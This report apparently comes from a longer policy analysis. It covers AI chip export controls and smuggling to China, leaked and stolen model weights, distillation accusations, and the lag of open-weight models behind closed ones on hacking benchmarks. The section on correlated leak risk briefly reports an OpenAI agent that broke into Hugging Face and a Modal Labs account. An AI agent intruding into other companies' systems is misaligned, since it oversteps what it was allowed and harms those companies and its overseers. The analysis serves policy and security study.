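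**Smuggling** is the hardest to measure. Smugglers usually buy servers through a company in a third country and send them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 in two ways. The first starts from the almost 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations, discounts doubtful cases, and scales up for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the volume each seems to handle, which gives 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

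The agreement between the methods is only mildly reassuring, because both include some of the same chips and press reports. Customs records are a separate clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

**Renting** chips was legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling computing time is not an export, because nothing is shipped to the customer. A Chinese developer could therefore use Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia without owning any. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate, lower than ChinaTalk's, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which put renting at 24 per cent of China's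 AI computing power in 2026 and smuggling at 22 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs because of the delay in long-distance connections. That delay would seriously hinder a run split between distant sites, but would matter much less if the whole run took place in a single Malaysian data centre.

The November rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence before providing the computing power of more than about 750 H100s to a company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or drop the customer. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use, but this exemption will be hard to police because ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems and also build advanced models. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that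 BIS had previously asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one.

**Domestic production** has grown quickly from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, and each is much more powerful, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

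Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If it has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The next constraint is processor quality, because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and China's leading factory can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can.

### Tracing chips after the sale

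Enforcement has depended on a few officers visiting warehouses. In 2025 eight American export-control officers covered the whole world, according to Mint. The government plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later. Visits can catch smugglers, but officers can be deceived. In December 2025 a company in Southeast Asia showed an officer dummy servers with labels peeled from the real ones, according to an American indictment. Prosecutors say the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

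That trick would not work if a chip could prove its location. For example, a trusted computer in Singapore could send the chip a random message, which the chip would sign with a secret key built into its hardware and send back. If the reply arrived within four milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 600 km away, because light travels only 1,200 km in that time, there and back. The chip could be in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water, but not in China. Several such computers in different places could narrow the position further.

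A Chip Security Act before Congress in 2026 would require location checks on controlled chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists it alongside bills on remote access and chipmaking equipment. The checks would quickly show officials that a chip had moved or stopped responding, but they would not bring it back or affect chips already in China. They also would not identify the chip's user. A rented chip in Johor would pass every location check while it trained a model for a company in Beijing, so the November rule has to rely on data centres to check who their customers are.

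Officials can also approve the wrong buyer. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, The New York Times visited the listed address of New Matrix, a Chinese company with permission to buy H200s, and found an empty building. Corporate records tied the company's owners to an investment firm under American trade restrictions.

### What success would look like

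If the aim is to limit China's share of the world's computing power, the controls look successful. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of that power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used a list of large known systems instead, put the shares at about 75 and 15 per cent. Neither count includes the chips China rents abroad. ChinaTalk includes them and still puts China's share at only about an eighth of the world total.

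China's own chips also look poor in both number and quality. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together, with 384 in one system. But its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The gap is wider in practice than on paper because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. This is one reason Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training.

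The performance of Chinese models is much less encouraging for Washington. According to Mint, researchers in both countries put the American lead at roughly six months, which is short given that the United States has about seven times China's computing power.

China's capacity to serve users falls somewhere in between. Serving users takes chips for every customer, every day, so a shortage should limit it even when a company can still train a good model. There are signs that it does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that most of the text from models by DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, is still generated on Western hardware. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, but low prices and reluctant customers could explain much of the gap.

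Chinese developers have complained of the shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In its technical report on the V3.2 model, published in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders playing down expectations of overtaking the United States. By contrast, a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells the alternative chips, so the complaints of developers who have to use them deserve more weight.

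### Whether the controls caused the gap

Nobody can observe how far Chinese models would trail without the controls. The controls could have caused the whole six-month lag, or China might have lagged by six months anyway. American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones. Five of them own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies with a tenth of the revenue might have bought far fewer chips even without the controls. But their revenue may be low partly because they have too few chips to serve customers.

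A rough calculation suggests that computing power alone does not determine the lag. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result halves about every 8.4 months. New computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If China's supply grows at that pace, the two trends together double its developers' effective computing power about every 4.3 months, and a sevenfold disadvantage takes about a year to make up. The actual lag is half that. Chinese developers may have made up the difference with better methods, by using a larger share of their chips for training, or by distillation from American models. The sevenfold figure also compares whole countries, and the gap between the largest training runs may be smaller.

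The strongest argument that the controls worked is that they limited how much computing power China has. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a large and growing Chinese deficit in computing power, and SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On this view, the controls worked wherever the government applied them consistently, and most of the leaks came from poorly designed rules. The A800 and H800 stayed legal for a year, the H20 for about eighteen months and large-scale renting of computing power for four years. Even so, King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) judges that the controls are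 working on the whole, but warns that a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's computing power by more than 60 per cent.

Critics reply that the controls pushed China to build a chip industry it might otherwise have neglected. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese rivals. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that Chinese chip production sped up under the controls, and argues that scarcity probably prompted many of the efficiency improvements Chinese companies have since published. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, likewise says that Chinese firms responded to the restrictions by innovating. If the critics are right, a few years of chip shortages may make China harder to pressure later.

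The Institute for Progress answers that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand whatever Nvidia does, and that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese companies even if American chips were freely available. Events in 2026 support the second point. Washington allowed H200 sales, but China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If the Reuters figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong alone would add about a fifth to China's computing power, so part of the present shortage is Beijing's own choice. Years of American restrictions may have helped persuade Beijing to refuse the chips, but allowing sales was not enough to change its mind.

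The argument that the controls push China toward efficiency is harder to dismiss. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to chips and capital was one reason China concentrates on efficient models and on putting AI to use. But American developers also have strong reasons to save computation, and they can copy whatever their Chinese rivals publish. The controls probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power and delayed its progress by some months. They probably also sped up the development of its chip industry, though without removing that industry's bottlenecks.

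### A state and a small group

The controls had unusual advantages against a state. A few companies in friendly countries make the best chips, memory and chipmaking machines. The chips are physical objects that China needs by the hundred thousand, with new ones every year to keep up. Even the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China came to only about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The controls therefore limited how much AI China could run more than how capable its best models were. That limit matters in a contest over how many AI researchers or cyberdefence agents each side can run, but it is much less useful if the danger lies in a single capable model.

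A small group needs few chips. One server with eight H100s or H200s can run many large open-weight models, and the limit in the November rule equals more than ninety such servers. Even in China, where the controls are strictest, the cases Epoch AI collected include a college student who dealt in six smuggled chips, and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops offering such chips in 2024. A criminal in Europe or the United States can buy or rent the same hardware legally. Location checks would not flag that hardware, because it would be where its owner said it was.

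The controls can still delay such groups indirectly. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a chip shortage that slows those companies also delays the release of models with a given capability that anyone can download. But if the shortage leads the companies to get the same result from fewer chips, their models will be cheaper to run once released, including for people whom no export rule would have reached.

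## Leaked and stolen model weights

Chip controls barely hinder a small group that already has a capable model. Against such a group, denial depends on keeping weights secret, which Hendrycks and colleagues assign to information security. Leading developers have lost control of a model's weights at least twice, in 2023 and 2024, and nobody could take the copies back. Good security can probably protect a lead of some months, but protecting one for ten years would take extraordinarily good security at every company with such a model, and competitors could still learn from the models' answers.

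### Why one leak is enough

Most of the cost of an AI model goes into making it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who gets the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, and enough chips to run the model. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

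Copying weights costs almost nothing, and the owner may not notice. As with a published model, nobody can recall the copies or stop the people who have them from removing the model's refusals. The developer also can't see what those people ask the model to do. Unauthorised use of a closed model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is easier to end because the developer can close the account.

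A public leak of model weights makes it harder to keep unrestricted AI from attackers than a secret theft does. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them from criminals and rivals, so the theft gives one attacker access. If the weights are posted on a public forum, anyone with the chips to run them can use the model.

### The known leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. It offered the weights case by case to researchers, officials and civil society groups. Soon afterwards a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the files. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so the files spread quickly and there is no central copy to delete.

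Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes the leak as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and said some people had tried to get around its approval process. It also sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. This did little good because by then anyone could download, alter and use the model, as Fortune (2023) reported.

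The second case began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. Testers soon suspected it came from Mistral. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had published deliberately. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy's source but cannot stop anyone from using the model. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but did not ask for the files to be removed.

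The model was still strong, although Mensch called it old. The Decoder reported that in users' early tests it matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model on most measures, and was second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. RAND says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly, and cites these two cases.

Both developers had already given the weights to people outside the company, so better security at their own data centres might have made no difference. Each organisation that receives a copy is another place it can leak from. Both models were weak by the standards of 2026, so the leaks show a good deal about how denial fails but very little about the harm that would follow from losing control of a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

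Later criminal cases have involved know-how instead of weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing over 2,000 confidential documents about the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips. According to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026), prosecutors accused him of pasting the material into a notes app, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to his own account. They also said he had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. The thefts began in May 2022, and Google uncovered them only in late 2023, after Ding had presented his startup to investors in China.

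In August 2026 a judge threw out the economic espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Prosecutors have since charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, as Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports. That allegation has not yet been tested in court.

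Thieves have probably taken more than the public record shows, since a state that had copied a leading model's weights would have no reason to announce it. National security experts told RAND that most attacks by well-funded state hackers never become public, and RAND notes that such intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. One requires only a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

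| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, records of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
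| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection to the outside world |

RAND's security levels include protection against insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. SL3 or SL4 would roughly meet the aim of Hendrycks and colleagues, who do not expect to stop a superpower from stealing weights. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

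The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also thought a developer had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

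Another dispute concerned limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, so stealing them over a slow connection takes a long time. A thief who could send out one gigabyte a day undetected would need about 1,000 days to steal a one-terabyte model, which would be badly out of date by then. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size first would cut the time to 100 days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that compression makes this kind of theft practical. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy and still performed very well. Developers therefore cannot rely on file size for protection unless they set the limit low enough to allow for compression, and a limit that low may interfere with legitimate work.

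### What developers meet now

Outsiders have little information for judging a developer's security. Several companies have published policies in which they promise stronger protection for more capable models and often name the attackers it should stop. RAND found in 2024 that these policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart said that developers' levels on RAND's scale were "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered her own estimate. She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer that allows this does not meet SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

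RAND's levels include outside checks, with external security reviews at SL2 and, at SL3, an elite outside team that sees the designs and code and tries to break in. But RAND said the levels were a guide for security staff, not a compliance regime, so a company can claim a level without anyone testing the claim. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first revision, sets out requirements for the highest level and might eventually give auditors criteria to check against. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

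Such an effort would still leave know-how exposed. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a developer can gather weights on a few guarded servers, but the techniques behind them are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts they consulted thought attackers at every skill level could spy through people. Stolen techniques are less immediately useful than weights because the thief still has to train a model, but they make that training cheaper.

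### How small risks add up

Several companies usually reach a given capability within a short time of one another, and a leak from any of them is enough to release it. If n holders each have an independent chance p of losing their weights in a year, the chance that none of them does so in t years is

P(no leak) = (1 − p)^(n × t)

With five holders and p = 5 per cent, the chance of a year without a leak is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. The table gives the chance for other periods and for safer holders.

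| Yearly chance of a leak, per holder | No leak in 6 months | No leak in 3 years | No leak in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 46% | 8% |
| 1% | 98% | 86% | 61% |
| 0.2% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |

A company with a 5 per cent yearly risk of a leak could easily go a decade without one and believe its security was sound. With five such companies, though, the chance that at least one has leaked passes 50 per cent after about two years and eight months. A 90 per cent chance that none of the five leaks in ten years requires a yearly risk of about 0.2 per cent at each company, or one leak in 500 years of operation, and no company could demonstrate that from its own record.

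Nobody knows the true risks, and 5 per cent is only an example. The number of holders is easier to observe, and developers have some control over it. If the five companies each give copies to three customers, there are 20 holders. At a risk of 5 per cent a year each, the chance of six months without a leak drops from 88 per cent to 60 per cent. Mistral's weights leaked through a customer that had been given a copy.

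Which column matters depends on how soon others will publish an equally capable model. If Chinese developers, many of whom release their weights, match a capability within their usual six months, a leak can make it spread at most six months sooner. Even mediocre security has a good chance of preventing a leak in that time. The ten-year column matters for keeping a capability from attackers indefinitely, which would also require stopping open releases.

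The formula also assumes that leaks at different companies are independent, but developers may share cloud providers, software and contractors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* that in July 2026 the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face also compromised an account at Modal Labs, a cloud company. The incident illustrates how one intruder can reach several companies in a single campaign, although it was not a theft of a developer's weights.

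Shared suppliers can make the chance of a safe decade higher or lower than the table suggests. If each company's 5 per cent yearly risk already includes the shared risk, the chance is higher because leaks tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where all five companies leak at once or not at all, the chance of ten safe years is 60 per cent instead of 8, although a leak then releases five models. If the shared risk is added to each company's own risk, the chance is lower. Suppose each company cuts its own yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, but all five depend on a supplier with a 2 per cent yearly chance of exposing their weights. The chance of ten safe years then falls from 90 per cent to 74, and no company can prevent that drop alone.

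Insiders also link the risk of theft at one developer to the risk at others. A foreign intelligence service can approach staff at every leading developer, and engineers who know one company's defences may later work for another. An insider can also bypass several protections at once. RAND's SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, but an employee with permission to pass five of them has only three left to defeat.

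### What limits the damage

A thief needs hardware to run a stolen model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on two of Nvidia's H100 chips. Compressed to a quarter of that size, it would fit on one. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. Each terabyte would need 13 H100s, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. A criminal gang that can rent servers could easily afford that, but a hobbyist with a laptop could not.

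As with export controls, a shortage of chips mainly limits the scale of use. A gang with two servers can run a few copies of a stolen model, while the developer runs thousands. Having so few copies would hamper a gang that wanted to search all the world's popular software for flaws, but not one that wanted a single good answer about a pathogen.

Thieves also depend more on other companies to run large models. The American telecommunications agency NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether takedown requests can work. A cloud company can shut down a stolen model it recognises, but not if the thief owns the servers or changes the model enough to disguise it.

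Stolen weights also go out of date. A year after a competitor steals a model, customers may no longer want it, and defenders may have newer models that can find and repair the flaws an attacker would use the stolen one to exploit. But Toner's argument about fixed capabilities implies that an attacker can still use an old model to break into a hospital that has not updated its software.

Under the timing rule, a leak shortens attackers' delay, L. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model would appear after six months and the defence takes 24 months to build and install. A leak after one month lengthens exposure from 18 months to 23. If the defence takes only one month, the same leak adds no exposure. The ageing of a stolen model thus limits the damage only if defenders use the time, and they won't know they have less time if nobody notices the theft.

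### Distillation

A competitor can gain some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights. For example, a company that wants a better coding model can send tens of thousands of programming tasks to a stronger model and train its own model on the answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades as rewards in training. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, and making it requires chips, engineers and a reasonably good starting model.

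RAND counts distillation among the ways of stealing a model's abilities, and its measures include limits on how much one account can query a model. But a company that sells access to a model cannot keep its answers secret from customers. Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

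In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
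| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic says the companies bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The totals average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as huge numbers of near-identical requests, shared payment methods and matching timing. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

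OpenAI made a similar complaint. According to Just Security, it told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. In September, American law enforcement and intelligence officials also accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*).

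When TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusations, none of the three companies had publicly answered them or replied to requests for comment. Anthropic traced the accounts using its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, though it says industry partners confirmed some of the findings. It also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported export controls on China. Its detailed account of how the networks operated makes the accusations credible, but the evidence comes from only one side.

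The figures do not show how much distillation helped. Anthropic says that China's rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, which could partly explain why the American lead is so short. But DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the alleged exchanges. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a model learned from them, or how well it would have done with training data from elsewhere.

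Anthropic has responded with better detection, stricter identity checks and warnings to other developers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. These measures can make distillation harder, but they are unlikely to stop it while companies sell their best models to millions of people.

Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because the company copying it wants its abilities and has little reason to reproduce its refusals. A small criminal group usually lacks the chips and staff to distil a leading model, but it can wait for a company to publish one it has distilled.

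## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers estimate that attackers must wait anywhere from about two to ten months for an open-weight model as good as a leading closed one. The estimates differ mostly because researchers test different abilities and count the time differently. For hacking ability, the best open-weight models of 2026 have appeared roughly four to seven months after closed models of similar skill.

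### How researchers measure the lag

The usual method is to fix a score on some test, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, and subtract the dates:

lag = date of the first open-weight model − date of the first closed model

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched it on several tests on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months on those scores. The example comes from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by the people who run one of them, WeirdML.

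A single release can produce several lags. Suppose closed models first score 50 per cent in January, 60 per cent in April and 70 per cent in July, and a new open-weight model raises the best open-weight score from 45 to 70 per cent in October. It reaches the three scores nine, six and three months after closed models did. The WeirdML team counts all three lags, which average six months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses only the model's top score, which gives a lag of three months.

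Both methods measure the age of the closed models that open-weight ones have already matched. Defenders would rather know how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched, but nobody can measure that until an open-weight model catches up. If closed models have just made a big jump, the measured lag won't reflect it.

The estimated lag can double depending on the benchmark. The WeirdML team found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may have trained on the public questions or very similar tasks, and the team speculates that the gap in real work is even larger. But private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. OpenAI's models may also have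 scored higher on FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, because OpenAI had access to most of its problems.

Small errors in a score can also move the lag by months. Epoch AI scored the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6 on its index of general ability. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, which is within Epoch AI's margin of error of 148 to 159, it would have ranked just below GPT-5, which came out more than eight months before it. The first model to reach a score has also often done a little better than it usually would. Testers tend to run more closed models, so those models have more chances of a lucky early result, which makes the lag look longer.

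Comparing release dates understates the closed models' lead. Developers have a model before they sell it, and Raschka counts only publicly available models, which leaves out Claude Mythos Preview. So the gap between the best AI that anyone has and the best that anyone can download is longer than his figures. That extra lead helps a hospital or a water company only if the developer shares the model or uses it on its behalf.

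### The British study of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gave AISI's first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

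The first set of tests had 70 tasks, each on a particular skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking encryption. Of these, 18 suited a technically trained person with little knowledge of security, 25 needed one to three years of experience, 19 needed three to ten, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

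AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's overall figure of a four to seven month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2, while V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

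Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in the comparison. AISI does not know whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks.

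The open-weight models were much cheaper to use at their developers' list prices.

| Model | One 100-million-token network run | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The task prices are for tasks that both models in a pair always solved, with GLM-5.2 paired with Opus 4.6 and V4-Pro with Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about 70 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which helps if only one run needs to succeed. Refusals were a minor obstacle. When V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, the testers asked again.

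AISI's networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have shrunk, but the newer figure is based on two models. AISI also warns that this figure does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

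### Hacking ability and general ability

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months across many kinds of test between January and May 2026, compared with its October 2025 figure of three months. The WeirdML team also thinks the lag has grown since R1 appeared, but AISI found that the lag in hacking ability was shrinking. These studies cover different abilities and periods, and none is good evidence of a lasting trend.

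Epoch AI also has an index for hacking alone. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on it was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months, counting back from October, and caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests. Counting back from August, when Z.ai published the weights, gives a lag of four or five months, similar to AISI's result on narrow tasks. Lyptus Research, which rates models by the length of hacking task they can complete, found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

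| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, narrow tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks (GLM-5.2) | almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking, index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
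| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |

A model can be close to the frontier in general but far behind it at hacking. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July 2026. But UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, judged it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It averaged 17 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies still thought Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once somebody had given it network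 access.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. If that is right, a company can copy a closed model's everyday abilities sooner than its hacking skill, and a general index will understate the lag in dangerous abilities.

### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind

Raschka's figures for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, show how a lag can grow while the model stays the same. The model scored 337 on a fixed-scale index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model in the 29 days since. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had by then reached 368.

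The lag drops when a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one. The lag measured on release day is therefore the lowest that model will ever have. If a new open-weight leader appears every 100 days and is 64 days behind when it arrives, the lag swings between 64 and 164 days and averages 114.

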